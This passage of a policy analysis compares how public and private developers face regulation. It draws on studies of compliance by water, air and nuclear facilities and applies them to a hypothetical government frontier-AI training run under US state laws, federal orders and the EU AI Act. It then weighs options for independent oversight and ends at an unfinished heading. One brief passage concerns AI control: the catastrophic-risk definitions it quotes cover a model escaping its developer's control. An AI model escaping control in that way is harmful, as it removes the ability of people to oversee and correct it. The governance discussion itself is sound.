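| Lost customers and reputation (R) | $5 million | $1 million |
| **Cost of complying** | **$11 million** | **$14 million** |
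| **Expected cost of violating** | **$12.2 million** | **$3.9 million** |

Only the company buys the equipment. If fines were the regulator's only tool, it would have to threaten more than $72 million to get the agency to buy it too, and the public would pay the fine.

Suppose penalizing the company costs the regulator $2 million, while penalizing the agency costs it $4 million because it has to fight the agency's allies. By the second inequality, the regulator would punish the company for any violation that did more than about $2.2 million of harm, but would punish the agency only if the harm exceeded about $6.7 million. This is why the agency is less likely to be fined to begin with.

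The result depends heavily on R, the reputational cost of a violation. If R were $12 million for the agency in this example, it would buy the equipment too. Konisky and Teodoro argue that a violation usually hurts a company's reputation more, because investors and customers can leave. But a mayor who has to explain unsafe water to voters may fear a scandal more than a company does, so we need data to tell which fear is stronger.

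### What Konisky and Teodoro found

The study compared public and private bodies in industries where both do the same work under the same rules. For air pollution, it covered 3,102 power plants, about 11% of them public, and 1,009 hospitals, about 18% of them public, from 2000 to 2011. For drinking water, it covered the 4,277 utilities that served at least 10,000 people, about 89% of them public, from 2010 to 2013.

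For each year, they recorded whether a plant or hospital was breaking the Clean Air Act, and whether the authorities had classed it as a high-priority violator, which usually means it has failed to meet core pollution standards. They counted each water utility's health and monitoring violations of the Safe Drinking Water Act separately. Health violations include exceeding the limit for a contaminant or failing to treat the water properly, and monitoring violations include missed tests and late reports.

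Konisky and Teodoro then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much ownership mattered when other factors were held constant. These factors included the facility's size or type, its violations and penalties the year before, and the income, poverty, unemployment and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county. The researchers also accounted for differences between states and between years, so a strict state or a change in federal policy should not distort the comparison. To study punishment, they looked only at facilities that were already breaking the rules.

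Public facilities did worse on all four measures of compliance, and the differences were statistically significant. The evidence on punishment was weaker. Regulators were significantly less likely to fine public violators of the air rules than private ones, but about as likely to take some action against them. Public water utilities also seemed less likely to face formal action, such as a citation or an order, but a gap that large would appear by chance about 18% of the time if regulators treated both groups alike.

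*Environmental Regulation*, a policy brief for a wider audience (Teodoro and Konisky 2015), gives these results as percentages, such as 20% more high-priority violations at public facilities than the average. The averages are low, so the absolute differences are much smaller.

| Public compared with similar private facilities | Relative difference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | About 1 percentage point, on an average of 11% |
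| High-priority air violator in a given year | 20% more likely | About 1 percentage point, on an average of 5% |
| Health violations at a water utility | 14% more | 0.02 a year, or one extra in 50 years |
| Monitoring violations at a water utility | 29% more | 0.18 a year, or one extra every five or six years |
| Fined for an air violation | 20% less likely | About 5 percentage points |
| Any punitive action for an air violation | 1% less likely | Close to zero |
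| Formal action for a water violation | Not given | About 3 percentage points |

The brief reports the last result as "3% less likely", but the underlying estimate is a fall of three percentage points, so it is not comparable with the 20% figure for fines.

In a typical year, then, about 6 in 100 public plants and hospitals would be high-priority violators, compared with about 5 in 100 similar private ones. Across thousands of facilities, that small gap adds up to a good deal of pollution. But the great majority of public facilities were complying, so the data fall far short of supporting Wilson and Rachal's suggestion that public enterprise and regulation may be incompatible.

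The clearest finding for air pollution comes from two industries. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of facility in EPA's main records, public ones still appeared slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They put this down to how much the facilities varied, which is reasonable, because a town incinerator and an aluminium smelter have little in common.

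### Disagreement over drinking water

Other researchers have used the same federal water records and reached different conclusions. Wallsten and Kosec (2008), in *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition*, examined every community water system in the country from 1997 to 2003 and concluded that ownership does not generally affect compliance. In an earlier version, they wrote that without competition, ownership may "simply not matter much" on average, and the pattern reversed for systems serving more than 100,000 people. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the published analysis contains several differences between public and private systems, and that these broadly agree with their own findings.

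Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, used more than two million violation records and found that public water systems had more health violations, while private systems had more monitoring and reporting violations. Konisky and Teodoro had found public utilities worse at both, although they left out small systems.

Fu, Liu and Swallow suggest that some private systems skip tests on purpose, because a missed test is cheap to fix, while finding too much arsenic may require new pipes or treatment equipment. In the comments attached to the records, they found many private systems that had missed a required sample and never sent it in. If private owners are avoiding bad results, their water may be less safe than the health figures indicate. A regulator that relies on developers to test their own AI models would have the same problem, whether the developers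 were public or private.

All these studies compare systems that may differ in ways the records do not show, such as the age of the pipes. In *Privatization and Quality*, Sorensen Montoya (2024) tried to avoid this problem by comparing changes in water quality at municipal systems sold to private companies, in four states, with changes at similar systems that stayed public. Privatisation led to about 1.4 fewer violations and a 20% fall in an index of regulated contaminants. The fall was 30% for contaminants that pose an immediate danger.

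This is the best evidence in favour of private ownership, because it covers water quality as well as paperwork and follows systems through a change of owner. But the average system in her sample had only 1.17 violations, so a fall of 1.4 implies that the systems sold would otherwise have done worse than average. Struggling towns sold them to companies that often had more money and expertise. A well-funded public system might gain much less from a sale. Other comparisons in her paper suggest that private systems charge more.

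Water Finance & Management's *New data suggests regulated water companies deliver higher quality water* describes a 2018 study that linked private ownership to higher compliance, and a follow-up that reached a similar conclusion. The private water companies' trade association, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion, paid for the follow-up.

Fines can explain little of the difference between public and private drinking water systems. According to Sorensen Montoya, the state normally responds to a first violation with a letter, a phone call or a visit, and issues citations and orders only if the problem continues. Money and expertise seem more likely causes, and both can vary under public ownership.

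### Public bodies that responded to enforcement

Davies and Probst's finding that public bodies break the Clean Water Act, which covers sewage and other waste water, more often than private ones comes from EPA's figures for 1998. Among large facilities, 34% of public ones and 29% of private ones were in significant noncompliance at some point in the year. Among small facilities, 25% of public ones and 11% of private ones were. Federal facilities also had a poor record, with 39% of large ones and 18% of small ones in significant noncompliance.

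These are raw figures, and nearly all the large public facilities were sewage works, which have to accept whatever people flush and so have less control over what they discharge than a chemical factory does. Elsewhere in the same data, public bodies did as well as private ones or better. About 10% of local governments' community water systems were in significant noncompliance, compared with 13% of private ones, probably because the public systems were larger. Among sites that handled hazardous waste, the public share of serious violations was about the same as the public share of sites.

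The best evidence on whether public bodies respond to punishment contradicts part of Konisky and Teodoro's theory. The University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises a study by the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson of waste water in six states from 1997 to 2016. They followed 728 private and 1,787 public facilities month by month. Public facilities committed fewer violations after regulators took action against them, but Earnhart and Jacobson found no significant effect at private facilities.

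Regulators were not lenient with municipal sewage plants, either. These plants broke discharge limits more often than private facilities, but they also faced enforcement more often and reported their violations more carefully. Other public facilities, such as hospitals and power plants, had fewer discharge violations than private ones and received less attention from regulators.

Earnhart and Jacobson think public plants may respond more because of motives other than money. One plausible explanation is that a plant manager who already wants to fix a problem can use a regulator's order to ask the city council for the money. In the model, enforcement would then lower B as well as add a penalty. For the private companies, the penalties may have been too small to matter.

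This fits some of the nuclear history. DOE paid more attention to chemical waste after the Y-12 ruling, which imposed no fine. Two of its enrichment plants met DOE's own standards only when they moved to NRC regulation.

TVA, one of Wilson and Rachal's main examples, later came under strong pressure from the NRC, which licenses its reactors as it does those of private utilities. In 1985 TVA shut down all five of its working reactors because of safety and management problems, and it had to satisfy the NRC before restarting them. The first restarted in 1988 and the last in 2007. The case shows that an independent regulator with control over licences can keep a federal body's plants idle for years, though one utility's troubles cannot show whether public owners generally run reactors better or worse than private ones. TVA also had coal plants and dams to fall back on, so its shutdown was easier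 to bear than closing a country's only AI project would be.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

Most of the public bodies in these studies are local. Konisky and Teodoro's data include nearly 8,400 facilities, of which the federal government owned only 137. Federal facilities complied less well than private ones, but the sample is small, and the results on punishment were mixed when Konisky and Teodoro separated the levels of government. A city water department also answers to a state agency or EPA, neither of which the mayor controls. But a federal AI laboratory and its regulator might both answer to the president, who could settle a dispute between them before any violation was recorded.

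Town water systems break the rules partly because they cannot afford repairs. For a national AI project, lack of money would probably be less of a problem and lack of time more of one. The project could have a huge budget and still be under pressure to finish before a foreign rival, much as DOE was under pressure to start its new reactors by July 2026. None of the studies measures how deadlines affect compliance.

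The rules for water are also much clearer than any rules for AI. EPA has set standards for more than 90 contaminants, and a laboratory can test a sample against them. Konisky and Teodoro even assume in their model that the regulator knows exactly who is complying. No comparable test shows whether an AI model is safe enough. When the standard is a matter of judgement, a developer's allies can more easily argue that there was no violation, and outsiders have more difficulty detecting lenient treatment.

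A private water company is usually a local monopoly that can recover the cost of new equipment through its prices, while AI companies face competitors and may fall behind if they spend months on safety work. Private ownership could therefore bring a smaller advantage in AI than in water, or none.

Finally, there are very few frontier projects. A regulator that oversees thousands of plants can punish one without endangering the electricity supply, and researchers can detect a difference of one percentage point. A country might have only one state AI project, and its leaders might believe they could not do without it. A threat to close it would then be even less believable than a threat to close a town's waterworks. A one-point difference in routine violations is also weak evidence about the chance of a rare disaster, and preventing such disasters is the main reason to regulate frontier AI.

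## What rules a government training run would face today

A training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP can serve as an example for comparing the rules for public and private developers. Training on 50 trillion tokens would take about that much computation for a model that uses a trillion parameters per token. That is three times the threshold in the American state laws on frontier AI and 30 times the one in the EU's AI Act. Solstice, the 100,000-chip machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, could finish the run in about 17 days if each chip sustained 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At $3 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $125 million.

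The rules for this run would depend on who carried it out, even though the model and its dangers would be the same. The developer could be a private company, the staff at Argonne, a company under contract to DOE, a defence agency, or a public authority in Europe.

### A private company

California has regulated frontier developers since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. In all three states, most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

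The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer writes the framework itself, but must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example because the model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction or escaped its developer's control. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months, so it cannot avoid the law by keeping a model to itself.

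New York and Illinois copied most of this.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a "person" | Not defined | Nongovernmental bodies only | Nongovernmental bodies only |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York in the version the Senate passed |

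Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and checks whether the company has complied with the law's transparency rules and followed its own framework, which is narrower than checking whether the model is safe. Under the Senate's version of the bill, a developer that skipped the audit would face the same fines as for other violations. California's legislators had planned independent audits from 2030 but dropped the idea, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature.

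No state official could forbid the run. New York and Illinois will not let a large developer train a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but this is closer to registering a business than to applying for a licence. The developer lists its addresses, owners and contacts and pays a share of the regulator's costs. In New York, failing to file costs $1,000 a day. Even the $1 million fine for a first violation is less than 1% of the run's computing bill.

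The laws apply to any developer whose models people in these states can use, wherever the developer is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models had passed the threshold when the firm wrote, but analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027.

### Federal measures for companies

Federal scrutiny of the company would be voluntary. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

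In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told officials to design a scheme for sharing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, whether it is a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

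The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting NSA both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside check on errors. The criticism is fair, but an NSA mistake would matter less under a voluntary scheme than under a licensing law. Separately, GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate early versions of their models.

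The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord concerns AI in general, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

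The companies have since agreed that by 31 December each should form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, when each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments are all the companies' own, and neither the accord nor Executive Order 14409 sets any safety rules for models that federal agencies train themselves.

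### A DOE laboratory

If Argonne trained the model on Solstice, the people running the job would work on a federal site for a private employer, UChicago Argonne. The University of Chicago manages the laboratory for DOE through this company. This arrangement makes the state laws hard to apply.

The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a person as an individual, a company, an association or "any other nongovernmental organization". Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, a copy of the current law, has the same definition, and Illinois uses almost identical words. These definitions exclude DOE but include UChicago Argonne, the limited liability company that is Argonne's contractor. The company would also meet the revenue threshold of $500 million a year, because the university that controls it counts as an affiliate and takes in far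 more than that. On a plain reading of the Illinois law, UChicago Argonne would be a large frontier developer.

Illinois probably could not enforce the law there, because Congress has not clearly allowed states to regulate AI work at federal sites. All three laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The legislators may have wanted only to avoid regulating military operations, but DOE could argue that the whole training run was a lawful federal activity.

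California does not define "person". Its courts tend to read general words like this as excluding public bodies when including them would interfere with the government's sovereign powers. Since DOE is largely immune from state regulation, the gap matters most for California's own projects. SB 53 also orders a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would probably belong to the University of California, but does not specify whether the safety rules would apply to a frontier model trained on it. New York's Act explicitly exempts Empire AI, the state's publicly funded computing consortium, entirely, and exempts colleges only for academic research.

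Even if a law did cover public bodies, its revenue test could still exempt some of them. A new federal AI agency that sold nothing would not count as a large developer, so it would not need a safety framework, and the attorney general could not fine it for failing to report an incident. DOE might meet the revenue threshold, but only because its Bonneville Power Administration sells billions of dollars' worth of electricity a year, which has nothing to do with AI. Legislators chose revenue to spare small companies, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a public project might be.

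DOE would set the rules for Argonne's run through its orders and the laboratory's contract. If the contractor broke them, DOE could cut its fee. DOE's legal power to fine contractors covers nuclear safety, worker safety and the protection of classified information, so it might be able to impose a fine if someone leaked a classified model, but not if the laboratory skipped a test for dangerous abilities.

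The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, also sets rules for civilian agencies' own AI. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep people in charge of it. These rules cover AI that helps make important decisions about people's rights or safety, such as who receives a benefit. They are not designed for a model that might be dangerous before anyone uses it, and an agency's own chief AI officer can waive some of them.

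### A company under DOE contract

A company that trained the same model for DOE in its own data centre would be easier for a state to regulate, because the state laws do not exempt federal contractors and the site would not be federal property.

But California's law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. DOE could override part of the law by, for example, writing a contract that forbade the company to publish test results the law requires. If the contract did not address publication, there would be no conflict and the company would still have to comply. New York's law has no such clause, though it lets developers black out material to protect national security.

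The size of the contractor would matter more than DOE's involvement. If OpenAI or Google did the work, it would have the same state obligations as it has for its commercial models. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue, which probably describes Arcee AI, would have to report serious incidents and publish a few basic facts about the model on release. It would not need a safety framework, and the attorney general could not fine it under these laws. DOE could add stricter terms to the contract, but it would then be setting and enforcing the rules for work it had commissioned.

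California law would also bar the contractor, as a frontier developer, from punishing safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The right to report to the state is valuable because the most obvious federal authority for a project like this would be DOE, which also wants the model finished.

### A defence agency

A defence agency is subject to even less outside control. It does not count as a "person" under the New York or Illinois laws, it is immune from direct state regulation, and the budget office's rules do not apply to national security systems. The Defense Department requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before anyone develops or uses them, but a general-purpose model is not in itself a weapon.

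Executive Order 14409 would add little. Its 30-day period comes before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, so it sets no date for a model that its owner does not plan to share. If the agency asked for a ruling anyway, the director of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, would decide.

Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI came closer to governing the military's own models. An accompanying framework banned some uses of AI by military and intelligence agencies and required them to manage the risks of others. The memorandum's standing has been uncertain since January 2025, when Trump ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda to decide which to rescind. Even before then, it mostly governed how agencies used AI, and it relied on each agency to apply the framework to itself.

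A general ban might not cover the agency either. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law, and if it did, its effect on a federal project would depend on its wording, because courts normally assume that "person" in a federal law does not include the government. A ban that stopped companies but not defence agencies would move the most dangerous work to the places with the least outside scrutiny.

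### A European public authority

The EU's AI Act is clearer about public developers. It defines a provider as any person, company, "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market, even free of charge. The Act has no revenue threshold. A national supercomputing centre that released this model would have to test it, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, just as Google would. It would also have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the run would pass 10^25 FLOP, which could be before training began.

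A government could avoid the Act's rules in several ways. The Act does not apply to models that a developer makes and uses only for scientific research, nor to research and development before a model reaches the market. Supplying a model counts as placing it on the market only if done "in the course of a commercial activity". A ministry that gave its model away could argue that this was not commercial activity, although under EU guidance on product law, non-profit bodies sometimes do engage in it.

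The law is less clear for a ministry that kept the model for its own use. The Act's preamble treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It exempts models used for purely internal processes, but adds that the duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. The preamble guides interpretation but lacks the force of the Act's articles, so a court might have to decide.

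The EU AI Act's military exemption covers AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does not mention the general-purpose models inside those systems, but this probably makes little difference for a model that never leaves the armed forces, because nobody has placed it on the market and national security remains the responsibility of each EU country. If the ministry of defence later offered the model to hospitals or police, the civilian rules would apply. The exemption is narrower than the American one for military reactors.

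Only the European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with no exception for public bodies. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, while a public authority that sold nothing would risk at most €15 million. For most other breaches of the Act, each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

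The five cases differ most on who can punish and what the public learns.

| | Private company | DOE laboratory | Company under DOE contract | US defence agency | European public authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules? | States require a framework, and the company writes it | DOE | States and DOE | The Defense Department | The EU, if the model is on the market |
| Who can look? | Assessors the company invites, and auditors in Illinois from 2028 | DOE, its inspector general and Congress's auditors | The same people as for the company and the laboratory | Officials and congressional staff with clearances | The Commission |
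| Who can stop the run? | No regulator | DOE, the president, or Congress by cutting funds | DOE, by ending the contract | The department, the president, or Congress by cutting funds | Its own government, though the Commission can restrict the finished model |
| Who can punish? | State attorneys general and the courts | DOE can cut the contractor's fee, but nobody fines DOE | DOE, and states if revenue is over $500 million | Almost nobody outside the department | The Commission, up to €15 million |
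| What does the public learn? | The framework, and a summary of risks on release | What DOE publishes or has to release | What the states require and the contract allows | Very little | A summary of the training data |

The American company faces heavier outside regulation than either federal agency, but no regulator could stop its training run either. The European authority is the only public developer in the comparison that an outside body could clearly fine.

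### Where promoters already judge

DOE both develops and evaluates AI. Through the Genesis Mission it tunes frontier models and trains its own scientific ones, while experts at NNSA test companies' models for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The 2024 memorandum directed DOE to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks and to launch a pilot project on training at frontier scale.

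It makes sense for DOE to do the testing because only people with access to nuclear secrets can tell whether a chatbot's answer about weapon design is dangerously accurate, and most of them work for DOE or its contractors. The AEC had the same advantage in the 1950s. But testing becomes awkward when the company is also a Genesis partner, because DOE could find serious faults in a model that its own scientists use.

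A Senate bill from September 2025, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have gone much further. It proposed a compulsory DOE evaluation programme for advanced AI, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers who released a model without taking part. DOE would have become the main federal evaluator of private frontier models while building its own, an arrangement close to the AEC's dual mandate.

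CAISI is better placed to judge a DOE model because it is part of the Commerce Department. But its published agreements are with companies, and it cannot order another department to change a model. It also answers, through the Secretary of Commerce, to the same president as DOE.

The European Commission also both supervises AI models and supports their development. Its AI Office, which supervises models, is part of the directorate-general for digital policy, which manages much of the EU's funding for AI. The AI Act also requires the Commission to develop Europe's AI expertise and capabilities through the AI Office. The Commission helps fund and govern EuroHPC, a partnership that buys supercomputers with European governments and is preparing larger "AI gigafactories". It has also helped fund OpenEuroLLM, a project in which European universities, companies and computing centres are building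 open language models.

This has not mattered much yet because publicly funded European models have been well below the frontier. EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GPUs. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per GPU, it would need roughly a year for the run in this example. A gigafactory with 100,000 newer chips could do it in weeks. The Commission would then have to judge the safety of a model that it had helped pay for and that European leaders would want to present as proof that the continent could compete.

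The European Commission is nonetheless more independent of a national project than DOE is of Argonne. A French or German minister cannot dismiss its officials, and the EU's courts can review its decisions. If one of the EU's own bodies trained the model, most of this independence would disappear. The European Data Protection Supervisor, a separate watchdog, can fine EU institutions for breaking the AI Act, but only up to €1.5 million. The Act also leaves supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission.

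### Checks that companies escape

A government project also faces a check that companies do not, because Congress decides each year whether to fund it. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that DOE was building in Texas, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it. No American regulator has comparable power over a private training run. But Congress cancelled the collider mainly because of its cost, and only after years of debate, whereas Solstice could finish this run in less than three weeks.

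GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, can examine DOE's files and publish what it finds, as it did when it showed that DOE had exaggerated the cost of outside regulation. DOE's inspector general can investigate without waiting for a complaint. Journalists can request DOE's records under freedom of information law, which does not apply to companies. DOE announced the release of its rewritten nuclear orders in response to such a request.

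These checks depend partly on the people they are meant to restrain. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including those at the Departments of Energy and Defense. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who had sued. The Secretary of Defense can also block an inspector general's audit to protect national security, but must notify Congress. Freedom of information law exempts classified records and many internal discussions, so the public would not have access to much of what an outsider would want to know about a military model.

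Governments may face less commercial pressure than companies. A federal laboratory has no share price and loses no customers if it delays a model by three months to finish testing. This could be an advantage in AI, where companies compete to release models first. But a president can set deadlines as demanding as commercial ones, as DOE's reactor programme showed.

### How much private scrutiny is voluntary

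Private developers receive their closest outside scrutiny under arrangements that no law requires. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

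These assessors probably see more than an inspector would under any of the three state laws. But they have no legal right of access, unlike the staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and they cannot stop the work either.

State law makes voluntary promises somewhat harder to break. California requires a large developer's framework to describe how it uses outside assessors, and the state can fine a developer for not following its framework. A developer can still drop a promise by changing the framework, but if the change is important, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A federal department doesn't have to be as open about weakening its own rules. DOE used its rewritten reactor orders for months before the public could read them.

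Companies also face lawsuits from people their products harm, and the new state laws leave existing rights to sue in place. The government is still immune from lawsuits over policy decisions, which could easily include starting a risky training run or skipping a costly test.

### For and against a public project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for a joint project between companies and the governments of the United States and its allies. The project would concentrate frontier training at a few heavily guarded sites. In Belfield's view, it could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects led by big technology companies or single countries. Belfield also predicts that training runs will soon cost tens of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford.

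Better security is the most convincing argument for the project. Few companies can protect a model against a determined foreign intelligence service without a government's help. The cost argument looks weaker than it did in 2024, because private investors have kept paying for larger runs. Belfield also assumed that computing power would continue to drive progress, and accepted that the case would be much weaker if it did not.

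The joint project was also only one part of Belfield's plan, which began with domestic rules that might eventually require a developer to submit a safety case and get a regulator's approval before starting a frontier run. The United States has since moved away from such rules. A joint project today would concentrate development as Belfield wanted, but without a regulator to approve its runs. The plan's final steps include merging the remaining projects into the joint one, which would then have no rivals among the allies. Belfield would also give the proposed international AI agency a dual mandate, to spread the benefits of AI and to monitor safety. Such mandates have a worse history in nuclear regulation than the paper acknowledges when it proposes this one.

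Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is much more suspicious of state control. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023), Thierer argues that rival countries would not obey a global AI authority, and that efforts to control the technology centrally could give governments dangerous powers of surveillance and coercion. Thierer prefers flexible standards, professional bodies and cooperation between many organisations.

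The worry about power also applies to Belfield's project, because a state that owned the only frontier models would also command the police and the army, which no company does. Allied governments might restrain one another, since each would have its own reasons to inspect the work, but they would also share an interest in declaring it a success. Thierer's alternative has the opposite weakness, because it leaves the most capable models with several competing companies, which decide whether to admit the inspectors who examine them most closely.

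## Ways to make oversight of a state project independent

Congress could put a government training run under a licensing agency, an advisory board, inspectors from another department, or some combination of these. All of them would look formally independent, but so did the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which by 2026 had one member and could not access a growing number of documents.

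### What independence consists of

Legal powers are of little use to an overseer if the developer, or the president who wants the model, can take away what the overseer needs to exercise them.

| What an overseer needs | How it can lose it | A rule that makes the loss harder |
|---|---|---|
| Members whom the developer did not choose | The president leaves seats empty, as at the DNFSB | Training cannot move to a new stage while the overseer lacks a quorum |
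| Members who can vote no and keep their jobs | The president fires them | The president must give Congress written reasons, and the Senate must confirm any replacement |
| Its own money | The developer pays for the reviews, or the White House cuts the budget | Congress funds it for several years at a time |
| Access to the model, the records and the staff | Officials call a document a draft, or refuse a security clearance | Test results and logs go to the overseer automatically |
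| Freedom to publish | A secrecy review never ends | Reports come out on a fixed date unless a named official objects in writing |
| Power to stop the work | Congress exempts a favoured project, as it did the Tellico Dam | Each stage needs permission, so silence means no |

Losing one of these safeguards can lead to losing another. After the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost its quorum, some DOE officials gave that as a reason for not answering its questions.

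### What has happened to the NRC since 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the obvious model for an AI regulator because Congress created it to be separate from the agency that builds reactors. Its five commissioners serve staggered terms, and the law lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set the 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors. It also ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations in consultation with the White House budget office, to cut staff, and to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power when licensing reactors. That last instruction restores a little of the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate. The order also reduced the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose doubts about the Fermi reactor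 the AEC overrode in 1956, to the minimum the law requires.

Three weeks later Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman, without giving any of the reasons listed in the law. Hanson's term had four years left.

The Supreme Court then ruled by six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), that a president can do this. The case concerned another agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had fired two of its members because their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who use it. The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners.

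The law protected NRC and FTC commissioners from removal in the same words, so the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* probably makes the NRC's protection ineffective too. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to reach other commissions with executive powers, such as issuing binding rules, deciding claims or suing in federal court. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) report in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* that critics think a president could use the ruling against the NRC.

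The Federal Reserve is the main exception. *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the court protected the central bank's leaders in a second case on the same day because of the bank's unique role in monetary policy. An AI regulator could hardly claim the same history.

As a result, Congress probably cannot give an overseer both power and job security. The Supreme Court accepted that the rule need not cover a body that exercises no executive power at all. A purely advisory board might therefore keep its legal protection against dismissal, but a regulator that could stop a training run almost certainly would not.

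A separate commission can no longer keep a determined president out of its decisions, but it would still make interference slower and easier for the public to see. The president can fire its members but needs the Senate to confirm new ones. The law on temporary appointments does not let a president put acting members on a commission that runs its own agency, whereas a president can immediately name an acting head for an agency run by one person. The NRC still had to publish its rule on DOE approvals and answer comments on it.

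### A separate licensing agency

A licensing agency would review the developer's safety case, and nobody could start training without its approval. This would deal with the main fault in DOE's reactor programme, where the office promoting the reactors also approved their safety analyses. Licensing can work on public bodies, as it did when the NRC kept the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors shut for years.

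Congress is considering similar oversight for companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

A licence for release would do little to control a state project, since a government might never release its model. The regulator would instead have to approve the start of training and the first internal use. The law would also have to explicitly cover the government's own projects, because they could otherwise be exempted as most government nuclear sites were in 1974, when Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a strong regulator but left those sites outside its control.

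Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department would separate it from DOE and the armed forces. But the Secretaries of Commerce and Energy serve in the same cabinet, and a president who wanted the model could tell the Secretary of Commerce to approve it. A licensing agency would expose that instruction only if it had to publish the reasons for its decisions.

### An advisory board with guaranteed access

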